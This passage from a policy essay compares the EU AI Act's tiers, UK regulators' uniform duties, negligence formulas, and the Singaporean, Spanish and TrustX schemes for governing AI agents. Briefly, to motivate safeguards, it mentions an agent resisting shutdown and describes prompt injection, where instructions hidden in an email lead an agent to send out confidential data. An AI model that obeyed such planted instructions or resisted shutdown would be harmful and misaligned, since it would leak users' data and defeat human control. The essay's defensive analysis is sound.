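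The AI Act treats the file sorter and the hiring recommender as supporters of this approach would want, but its treatment of the payment agent fits the approach less well. That agent can empty a company's bank account with nobody watching, yet it is subject to fewer obligations than the hiring recommender, which waits for a recruiter to decide. The Act's strict tier does not cover the payment agent, though other laws may, including those on data protection and payments.

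This is because the Act's high-risk list covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a retailer that pays the wrong supplier has mostly lost money. One argument for this distinction is that the retailer chose the agent and can switch it off, while the job applicant may not know an agent is involved. But suppliers and employees could also suffer if the retailer couldn't pay them.

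A supporter of regulation by use could reply that the list is too short, but that this is no reason to base obligations on autonomy instead. Extending the list might be slow, though. The Commission reviews it every year but can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering ordinary company payments would probably need new legislation.

### An agent with no fixed purpose

The main objection to regulating agents by use, which Interface raised, is that many agents have no fixed use. The Act's tiers depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. But a company might use a general office agent to sort files on Monday and to rank 300 job applicants on Tuesday. The software is the same on both days, but the second task is high-risk, and the provider may never find out about it.

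*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this a "classification dilemma" and describes two options for the provider. It can exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and by technical means, or it can build the agent to meet the strictest tier it can reasonably foresee. If it does neither, it may take on a high-risk provider's duties when a customer uses the agent for a high-risk task. Both options have drawbacks. A block on hiring tasks has to detect them however a manager words the request, and building for the strictest tier means that customers who only want files sorted pay for testing suited to a hiring tool.

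The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) place most of the responsibility on the provider. If the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The guidelines are still a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

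That would change the answer for many products. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed system is high-risk, and warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research. On this reading, the general office agent would be high-risk from the day it went on sale, even for a customer who only used it to sort files.

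Others worry that the test of intention exempts too much. The European Partnership for Democracy (2026) argues that the test makes it very hard to bring almost any AI application that affects elections into the high-risk tier. Even microtargeting political adverts hardly fits the Act's narrow definitions. Both complaints can be right, because a test based on what the provider wrote will catch a harmless product if it is carelessly advertised, and careful paperwork will keep a dangerous one out of the high-risk tier.

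#### When the customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes an agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The 2026 amendments confirm that the original provider doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

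This is fair to a provider that tried to prevent the use, but it does less for the 300 applicants. Their protection depends on an employer that must assess a system it did not build, with no right under this rule to the documents it would need. A large employer with lawyers would probably avoid this, but a small one may not realise that typing a request has made it the provider of a high-risk system. It is also unclear whether a single request is enough to change an agent's purpose, though the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

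Splitting the work between agents is unlikely to avoid the rules. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second scores them and a third draws up the shortlist. According to Open Legal Blog Archive, the Commission's draft treats such a combination as one system if its joint output is meant to materially influence a decision about a person, unless the parts are genuinely separable. The first agent might qualify for the exemption on its own, but probably not as part of the combination.

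#### Classifying the action instead of the product

*AI Agents Under EU Law* also suggests a way to handle an agent whose use changes from one hour to the next. Software around the agent would check each action when the agent proposes it, and match it to a type of decision, the business process that decision belongs to, and the field that process is in. The action would inherit the legal duties attached to those categories. The software would use these duties, along with live information such as the model's confidence, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. The agent could go ahead with sorting files, but ranking applicants would trigger the rules for hiring.

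Tying obligations to how an agent is used suits agents better than a label fixed at sale, and it would let the provider sell one product without treating every customer as an employer. But the software has to recognise a hiring decision, which is difficult if the manager asks only for "the ten strongest people in this folder". This approach also can't replace testing before release, because it is too late to test the agent for bias once a manager is already using it to hire.

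The newest prohibition in the Act treats intention differently. It bans AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, and also systems that can easily do so, if this is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by changing the system's stated purpose. Lawmakers could apply a similar test to general-purpose agents, asking whether an agent can readily rank job applicants and what the provider has done about it. But such images are always unacceptable, while ranking applicants is lawful and many employers want it. For hiring, the test would have to lead to duties, with a ban only as a last resort.

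### Is the Act really based on risk?

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, agrees that obligations should follow risk but thinks that those in the Act often don't. The technology industry group CCIA Europe supported his research, and several of his conclusions would mean lighter duties for its members, though some of his arguments support more regulation.

The main target of criticism is the list of high-risk uses. Ebers argues that lawmakers chose it through political compromise, with little evidence about which systems cause harm. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers. The list covers whole types of use, regardless of how risky the particular system is. It therefore includes harmless tools, whose providers must then prove that the exemption applies,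 and leaves out risky ones, such as care robots that talk with elderly people every day but do not count as medical devices.

The payment agent's provider therefore never has to assess the risk under the Act. The duty to run a risk management system begins only after a system has been classified as high-risk, so the detailed risk assessment comes too late to affect the system's tier.

Ebers has three other main complaints:

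- The Act does not weigh benefits against risks. EU law on medical devices allows a maker to justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.
- The computing threshold for general-purpose models is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model can be just as risky. Ebers also reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups below it.
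- Predictable software in a listed area faces the same requirements as systems that learn from data, even though it is easier to control.

Most of the proposed remedies would not need a new law. Ebers wants the Commission to use its existing powers to revise the high-risk list and the exemption based on evidence, with benefits as a separate factor. The Commission could also add to the computing threshold or replace it with better measures. Under new guidelines, the high-risk requirements could apply according to how autonomous and adaptable a system is. This would bring autonomy further into the Act, though only for systems that were already high-risk.

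Lawmakers have since dealt with part of the critique. Ebers complained that makers of AI-driven machinery faced two overlapping sets of rules, and the 2026 amendments moved most of these makers' AI duties into the law on machinery. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. They did not change how lawmakers choose the uses in Annex III.

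The criticism of the evidence is strong, but a list produced by political compromise can still be right to include hiring. Judging each system separately would require probability estimates that nobody has for most new agents. A list is cruder, but a provider can read it and get a rough idea of which obligations apply.

Ebers's argument for a more flexible system is also in tension with its own claims that violations of fundamental rights can't be ranked from trivial to serious and that looking at risk across society can hide severe harm to individuals. A hiring recommender might make recruitment faster and slightly more accurate overall while treating disabled applicants unfairly, and weighing benefits against risks could make that look acceptable. A fixed rule may therefore protect people from discrimination better than a more flexible system would.

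### China's draft grading standard

China is considering a method that relies less on a fixed list. On 15 July 2026, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard for developers and operators to use when they grade AI applications. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes two steps. The first identifies the kinds of risk from three attributes:

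- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- the system's capability and autonomy.

The second step sets the grade based on the probability and severity of harm. The five grades are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The strictest grade that applies becomes the grade for the whole application.

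Probability and severity therefore determine the grade, and autonomy helps identify the risks to be graded. The unattended file sorter should still get a low grade because its mistakes do little damage. The hiring recommender could get a higher one, since the draft's list of risks includes ethics as well as cyber systems, information, the physical world and human cognition. The payment agent would probably be treated as higher risk than under the EU's list, because finance is one of the named settings and harm is more likely when nobody can stop a wrong payment.

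This is closer to the case-by-case assessment that Ebers recommends, and it has the same weakness. Someone has to estimate how often a new payment agent will go wrong, and the draft leaves the grading to developers and operators, who may prefer a low grade. The draft's effect will also depend on which duties regulators attach to each grade.

Some dangers don't depend on how an agent is used. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added loss of control to its list of risks. An agent that resisted being switched off would be dangerous in a payments department or a file store, and a list of uses would have no obvious place for that risk. In the EU, it falls mainly under the rules for general-purpose models, which impose duties regardless of use.

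## The case for the same duties whatever the autonomy

If the payment agent sends a supplier's money to a stranger, the retailer still owes the supplier, whether a clerk approved the payment or the agent made it alone. The case for uniform duties applies the same reasoning to the rest of the law. A company that uses an agent should have the duties it would have if its own staff did the work, however little supervision the agent gets.

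Uniform duties avoid disputes about which tier a system belongs in. Under a tiered law, a company could argue that ranking job applicants is only a preparatory task and so calls for lighter duties. A uniform law may not even need to define an agent, because it can cover a company's conduct whether people or software carry it out.

There is also no lighter tier under uniform duties, so a provider can't reduce its obligations by calling its agent an assistant or adding a nominal approval button.

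A company also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. If less control meant less responsibility, a company could reduce its responsibility by supervising less. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about a discounted fare, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable.

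A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The hiring recommender's provider would be making much the same defence if it pointed to the recruiter's approval.

### How British regulators apply existing law to agents

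The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its regulators apply existing law to agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the data protection regulator (ICO); and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

The DRCF's foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March, accepts that agents may operate with some autonomy but adds that "this does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The regulators meant it to prompt debate and said it was not policy, but their later statements take the same approach. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf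 of consumers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

In the letter, the regulators also complained that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). This is a weakness in the British approach, because regulators who don't approve agents before release depend partly on companies coming forward. Loosemore adds that nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

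One agent can fall under all four regulators. The foresight paper describes a retailer's customer assistant that recommends products, arranges returns and issues refunds. The CMA might look at how it handles refunds, and the ICO might look at what it does with customers' data. If it recommends store credit or insurance, financial rules may apply, and if it searches other shops' websites for prices, Ofcom may treat it as a search service. So the retailer's duties depend mostly on what the assistant does, and only occasionally on its autonomy.

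Data protection law is the main exception. It requires meaningful human involvement when a system uses personal data to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, so the rule depends on both autonomy and stakes. The ICO does not accept token involvement, so having a recruiter approve every shortlist unread may not be enough. British law is therefore less uniform than the regulators' general statements suggest.

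#### What the FCA expects

The FCA has no rules specific to agents and says it does not plan any for AI in general. Its page of 23 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), sets out what it expects from financial firms and technology companies under the existing rules. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they built it or bought it. The FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs.

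This duty is uniform, but it takes more work to meet when the agent is more autonomous. A bank that uses the drafting assistant could probably explain its controls in a paragraph. If the bank let an agent move customers' money overnight, it would have to explain what stops a wrong payment when no one is watching, including when markets or systems are under stress.

Uniform duties remove disputes about how autonomous an agent is, but companies can still dispute whether a particular law covers what it does. In the financial sector, some activities, such as payment services and credit broking, may need the FCA's authorisation, and companies can't avoid this by calling themselves technology providers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that bring it under regulation.

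### Five levels with no duties attached

The DRCF's foresight paper also describes a spectrum of autonomy. It cites Feng and colleagues' levels but defines its own.

| Level | What the system does | Closest of the four example agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what its user asks in the moment | None |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes actions, but leaves its user to decide whether they go ahead | Drafting assistant, hiring recommender |
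| Operator | Handles a limited workflow from start to finish once its user authorises it | File sorter, payment agent |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates long tasks without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | None |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | None |

In March, the regulators placed most agents in use at the assistant and operator levels of the autonomy spectrum and called the top two levels mostly theoretical. They use the spectrum to describe agents and attach no duties to its levels.

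Many firms would like their duties to depend more on an agent's autonomy. The DRCF (2026) summarised its consultation with industry in April and reported that firms wanted duties that fit what an agent does, how much autonomy it has and where people use it, rather than a single rulebook for all agents. They also wanted tiers of liability. Some of this is self-interest, since many firms would have lighter duties under such a system, but they also have practical experience of how much agents differ.

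The IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reports, however, that firms preferred to build on existing law rather than have new legislation specific to agents. Regulators can meet both wishes by keeping the written duties the same and expecting more from firms with riskier agents, which is roughly what the FCA does.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

Two people who both want uniform duties for agents may be asking for very different laws. They could mean any of these:

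- **The same responsibility for outcomes:** whoever runs an agent answers for the harm it does, whatever precautions they took.
- **The same standard of care:** everyone must take reasonable precautions, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances.
- **The same list of procedures:** every agent goes through the same tests, keeps the same logs and needs the same approvals.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a strong version of responsibility for outcomes. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, whether Google or a private individual at home, would be responsible for whatever it does. The post would extend this to criminal liability by treating a company's AI as an employee. That extension is the hardest part to defend, because convicting a careful company punishes it for something it could not reasonably have prevented, while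 making it pay for damage at least compensates the victim.

Most British rules for agents are closer to a standard of care. For example, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and a firm can foresee more harm from some agents than from others.

A uniform list of procedures is the least attractive of the three, at least when it is long. A long list would put the drafting assistant through tests designed for the payment agent, and the cost could stop people from using harmless products. A short list for all agents is easier to defend.

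The DRCF's rule about organisational responsibility does not determine which of these a country should choose. It is compatible with tiers, since a company that uses a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act also can't blame the agent for its own failures.

### How one standard can demand different precautions

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. The case concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody there. In Hand's formula, a company should take a precaution when:

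cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the right-hand side should count only that part.

Suppose an extra automatic check costs 50p per action and catches every mistake. On the earlier figures, the drafting assistant creates 10p of risk per email, so the check costs more than it saves and the standard does not require it. The payment agent creates £2 of risk per payment, so its company has to buy the check, even though both companies have the same duty.

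The formula also accounts for autonomy. If a clerk approved each payment and caught 90% of the mistakes, the remaining risk would be 20p, and the formula would no longer require the 50p check. If the retailer then removed the clerk, the formula would require the check again, without an official having to move the agent to another tier. China's top court similarly tells judges to weigh autonomy among several factors when they decide who was at fault.

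The formula needs a probability of harm, though, and for a new kind of agent that is as hard to estimate here as it is under tiers. The size of the loss can be just as uncertain. Suppose a bias audit costs £100,000 and would save 200 qualified applicants from losing an interview. If a lost interview is valued at £50, the audit prevents £10,000 of harm and the formula does not require it, but at £5,000 it prevents £1 million of harm and the formula does. Many people would also object to putting a price on discrimination at all.

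In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues try to define the standard of care for agents more precisely. They use technical research on autonomy, complexity and adaptability to identify the harms a company should foresee. This would give judges something better than intuition, but it would not supply the missing probabilities.

### Who does the scaling, and when?

Tiers and a general standard of care can therefore both require more of riskier agents, but they differ in who decides how much more, and when.

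| Approach | Who decides how much care an agent needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Lawmakers or regulators | Before release |
| A standard of care | The company, and later a court or regulator that reviews its choice | Before release, and often again after harm |
| Liability without fault | The company, which pays for the harm whatever it decided | Before release |

The argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they know more about their own agents. The retailer knows how many payments its agent makes and can see when they go wrong. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 payments a year and the retailer bears every loss. Without the extra check, the retailer can expect to lose £200,000 a year. The check costs £50,000, so the retailer would buy it even if no official required it.

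A judge who reviews the company's choice has a different advantage, which is knowing what went wrong. But the danger tends to look more obvious after an accident than it did before, so the judge may decide that a sensible company was careless.

### When the threat of paying is too weak

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, which is the obvious objection to relying on it. The threat of having to pay can still make a company careful beforehand, as the retailer's calculations show, but only if it expects to pay for most of the harm it causes.

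That expectation is weakest for harms that victims can't see. An applicant who gets no interview rarely learns that an agent marked them down, and giving every applicant the same right to complain does little for those who don't know they have grounds. If one in a hundred of the 200 applicants brings a successful claim for £5,000, the employer pays £10,000 for £1 million of harm, far less than the £100,000 audit would cost. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) raises a related concern. It accuses the British government of a "continued failure" to deliver AI regulation based on human rights, and cites a parliamentary committee that listed the right to an effective remedy among its main principles.

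The threat of liability also weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a start-up worth £10 million has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most £10 million, so its own expected loss is only £10,000. It has little financial reason to spend £100,000 on preventing the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars, if insurers charged more for dangerous agents. But they would have to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened.

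Courts are also slow compared with AI development. In the Air Canada case, a dispute over several hundred dollars, the tribunal ruled about 15 months after the chatbot gave its advice. A company may replace its agent several times in that period, so a ruling can arrive after the software is no longer in use.

These objections are strongest against relying on lawsuits alone. Britain's regulators don't have to wait for a victim to sue. The FCA can question a firm about its controls before anything goes wrong, and the ICO expects organisations to assess the impact on people's data before they start high-risk processing. This protects the job applicants better than a right to sue, provided the regulators have enough staff to check.

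### What a company can know in advance

A company cannot tell from a duty to avoid foreseeable harm whether its agent may pay a £900 invoice without approval. Large firms can ask their lawyers, but the lawyers may also be unsure. Firms told the DRCF that smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clearer guidance on data protection.

Regulators are filling the gap with guidance. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that on 9 March the CMA published practical steps for businesses that use agents. In October, the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn partly from its supervision of firms, and it updated the page on 1 December. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits. Among other things,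 the FCA advises consumers to approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits they set beforehand.

But the more precise this guidance becomes, the more it resembles the thresholds that uniform duties are meant to avoid. The DRCF's foresight paper recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. If a regulator suggested requiring approval for payments of £500 or more, companies would soon treat £499 as safe. Supporters of uniform duties can reply that a regulator can revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute. A company can also usually depart from guidance if it has a better safeguard, but it may have to follow a statutory threshold regardless.

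Older rules may also fit agents badly even when they clearly apply. A shopping agent can compare products, accept the terms, pay and share the customer's data almost at once. Consumer law requires a business to give customers important information before they decide, but a customer using an agent may not notice the separate decisions. The Mills Review, which examined AI in financial services for the FCA, concluded that the current rules were a strong foundation. But according to Freshfields (2026), the review expected several of them, including the Consumer Duty and senior managers' responsibilities, to come under growing pressure as AI becomes more autonomous.

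### Gaps in the developer's liability

The British rule is clearer about the organisation that uses an agent than about the company that developed the underlying model. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in legal liability for agents, especially for model developers.

Such gaps matter because a deployer like the retailer can cap its payment agent's spending but can't repair a flaw in a model that another company trained. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same model. The developer could fix the flaw for £100,000, or each retailer could spend £5,000 on a check that catches the resulting mistakes, for a total of £5 million. If only the retailers are liable, the developer has little legal reason to make the cheaper repair. A large retailer might demand the repair in its contract, but a small one probably has to accept the developer's terms.

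An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for developer liability, since AI is so opaque and complex that other parties struggle to find or correct defects. But it argues that a doctor who uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate should bear some responsibility too. This seems right, so "the same responsibility whatever the autonomy" can't mean that one party always bears all the liability.

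Legal scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch wants targeted refinements and thinks that only complex systems and those that benefit third parties raise distinctive problems. Many agents are complex systems, though, so the exception may be large. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, describe a Stanford white paper arguing that autonomy alone should not leave a gap in responsibility. That principle does not determine how the developer and the deployer should divide liability.

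The answer matters most where governments plan to rely on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue. In Europe, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a company releases its agent. A duty that applies only to deployers would not cover this case, because there is no deployer yet. The forum post's principle would cover it, since the developer is running the agent.

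Even a clear liability rule doesn't help a victim who can't prove what happened. Suppose the payment agent gets a supplier's bank details from an invoicing agent, which got them from a third company's agent, and the account number is wrong. Srinivasan (2026) argues that without a record of what the agents passed on at each handoff, a claimant has almost no way to establish which one caused the harm. Most multi-agent systems don't currently keep such records. A government that relies on liability therefore has good reason to require logs before anything goes wrong, even from agents that look harmless on their own.

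## Common minimum duties with stricter ones added

Researchers and regulators often propose four duties for every agent, even one as modest as the drafting assistant: keeping logs, having an identifiable person or organisation that answers for the agent, having a way to stop it, and having a process for reporting incidents. These would be the common minimum, and stricter duties, such as testing by an outside body, would apply only to some agents.

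Another mixed design attaches the stricter duties to actions. For example, an agent could read files freely but need a person's approval to send money. A country could adopt both designs, since someone has to keep the logs and answer for the agent regardless of which actions need approval.

### What every agent would have to do

Having an identifiable responsible party matters most when something has gone wrong and nobody knows whose agent did it. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists proposals that Kolt surveys, including identifiers that show when an agent took part in an activity and others comparable to business registrations. It also describes a scheme by Werbach in which an agent's registration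 would record its function, responsible deployer, access to data and autonomy. Registration would bring legal protections, which would give deployers a reason to register. The EU's registration duty is narrower because it leaves out agents that are not on the high-risk list, which are probably the majority.

Many companies can't yet identify agents even on their own systems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

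*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on a common baseline for logs, which should be recorded automatically, reveal any tampering and hold enough detail to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. But this agreement is more about what makes a good log than about who must keep one. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires logs only for high-risk systems.

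*The Integrator Advantage* includes a kill switch and an incident process in its minimal set. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an incident process in which the company identifies the agent, reconstructs what it did, works out which safeguards failed and decides which person is accountable. Both proposals concern what happens inside the company, so a legal duty to report incidents to a regulator would go further.

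These duties add little burden, mainly because software automates most of the work. If the payment agent logs two kilobytes for each of its 100,000 payments a year, the year's log takes up 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of phone video. Naming a responsible manager is quick, a company can often stop an agent by cancelling its login, and reporting takes little effort when there is nothing to report.

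The duties also don't depend on anyone's estimate of an agent's risk, so they still help when lawmakers have underestimated it. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) imagine an agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops worldwide. A bad update could disable a huge number of machines, but the agent fits no category on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Under a common minimum, its provider would at least know which laptops it had changed and be able to stop it. Such gaps are unsurprising because, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use.

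Logs do create privacy risks. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent's logs and memory could be used to build detailed profiles of employees. A log of the drafting assistant's work also records who wrote to whom and when. A universal duty to keep logs therefore needs limits on what they contain and how long companies keep them.

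### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the most detailed official version of a mixed design. The digital ministry, MDDI, announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describing it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June.

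IMDA sorts the features of an agent by whether they affect the likelihood of harm or its impact. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted data all raise the likelihood of error. Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. IMDA doesn't convert these factors into a score.

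Some of the recommendations apply to agents in general. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It should have only the tools it needs, and the organisation should test it, log what it does and be able to take it offline.

Human approval depends on the action. IMDA suggests requiring it for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
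- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The framework is less clear about small payments. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, but elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A retailer could probably follow the framework whether it required approval for every payment or only for larger ones.

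IMDA prefers limits built into the system over written instructions, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction. For example, a payment tool that rejects anything above £100 is safer than a prompt telling the agent not to spend more. If an action needs approval and the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse it. IMDA also wants organisations to track how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they answer, since people may approve requests without reading them.

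#### How companies sort actions

One of the framework's company case studies covers Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
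|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to use an engineer's time, but Dayos may be too relaxed about tier 1. It calls these actions fully reversible and says errors do no lasting damage. Reversing an action doesn't always undo its harm, though. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change the password again but can't undo what the impostor has already read.

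Tencent's coding agent also varies how long an approval lasts. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit them expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a familiar command starts to look suspicious, the agent has to ask again.

#### The traffic light proposal

Hacker and Holweg propose a similar idea for EU contract law, which has to settle when an agent's actions bind the company using it. Under their "traffic light" system, the authorisation a task needs would depend on its operational risk. They would also create a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent, whereas Singapore's framework leaves each organisation to decide which actions are off limits.

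For autonomous agents in high-risk settings, Hacker and Holweg also want rules on how often people must review the agent's work and what they must record. These stricter duties depend on both stakes and autonomy, so they would not cover the file sorter or a hiring recommender whose rankings are always reviewed by a recruiter before they are used.

### The Spanish "rule of 2"

The Spanish guidance, from February 2026, looks at combinations of abilities. Its "rule of 2" began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents. The rule concerns three abilities:

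1. processing information that the organisation doesn't control, such as incoming email
2. accessing sensitive information
3. acting automatically, inside or outside the organisation.

An agent with all three abilities is dangerous because an attacker can hide instructions in an email, which is called prompt injection. The agent reads the email, follows the instructions, finds confidential data and sends it out. AEPD would therefore allow at most two of the abilities together and would attach a condition to each pair.

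| The agent can | Condition |
|---|---|
| Process uncontrolled information and access sensitive information | It takes no automatic action without human supervision |
| Access sensitive information and act automatically | The organisation can guarantee the integrity and security of the information the agent uses |
| Process uncontrolled information and act automatically | It has no access to sensitive or personal data |

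The payment agent breaks the rule if it reads invoices from outside, sees suppliers' confidential bank details and pays automatically. The retailer could fix this by having a person approve the payments, or by accepting invoices only through a secure system that verifies their source and contents. It could also hide the bank details, so that the agent chooses a supplier's reference number and separate software fills in the account. Terminal 3, another company in Singapore's case studies, similarly hides salaries and account numbers from its payroll agent. It also caps each month's transfer and uses hardware to block anything outside the agent's authority.

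Hiding the details protects the data better than it protects the money. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name could still lead the agent to overpay, so the retailer would also need a spending limit.

The rule also barely addresses harm that involves no attacker. The hiring recommender satisfies it as long as a recruiter approves every action, even if the rankings are biased. AEPD calls the rule a good starting point and a minimum focused on cybersecurity, and says that organisations must also consider whether the data is accurate, complete and free of bias.

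In its guidance on managing agents under existing data protection law, the AEPD expects an organisation to set an agent's autonomy separately for each use of personal data, and to justify and document the decision. An office agent could therefore have more freedom when filing meeting notes than when handling medical leave.

### Two schemes for use inside organisations

Companies also need a way to decide which of their own agents need extra care. Two schemes for this, neither of them law, are TrustX Agent Risk Classification and the Allowed Autonomy Level. TrustX uses an agent's autonomy to help decide which controls it needs, while the Allowed Autonomy Level uses the risk to decide how much autonomy an agent may have.

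#### TrustX Agent Risk Classification

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, its authority to act, how many people a failure would affect, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is. The company also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The tier then follows from the highest score:

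- **Tier 3:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.
- **Tier 2:** the highest score is 2.
- **Tier 1:** every dimension scores 1. Autonomy level 3 or 4 can move a borderline agent up to tier 2.

The method also averages the scores, with a cut-off at 1.5, but the average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and any higher score already moves the agent out of tier 1.

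TrustX's tier 1 controls include documentation, basic human oversight and logs. Tier 2 adds a kill switch, limits on the model's behaviour and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and may require the board's approval. TrustX's minimum requires less than the four duties above, because a kill switch is required only from tier 2 and reporting to regulators only from tier 3.

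Liu and colleagues use the highest score because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is reasonable for the payment agent, whose power to empty a bank account matters even if it has little memory and is isolated. But the file sorter also lands in tier 3, because nobody watches it and it therefore scores 3 for autonomy. The hiring recommender probably does too, because it handles regulated personal data. With three of the four example agents in the top tier, the scheme doesn't help a company much in deciding where to look first.

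Liu and colleagues place none of their seven illustrative agents in tier 1. Even a coding assistant that only suggests text is in tier 2. Their transaction agent is also in tier 2 because they score its authority to act at 1, although an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 under their own criteria. They acknowledge that users may interpret the scoring differently.

#### The Allowed Autonomy Level

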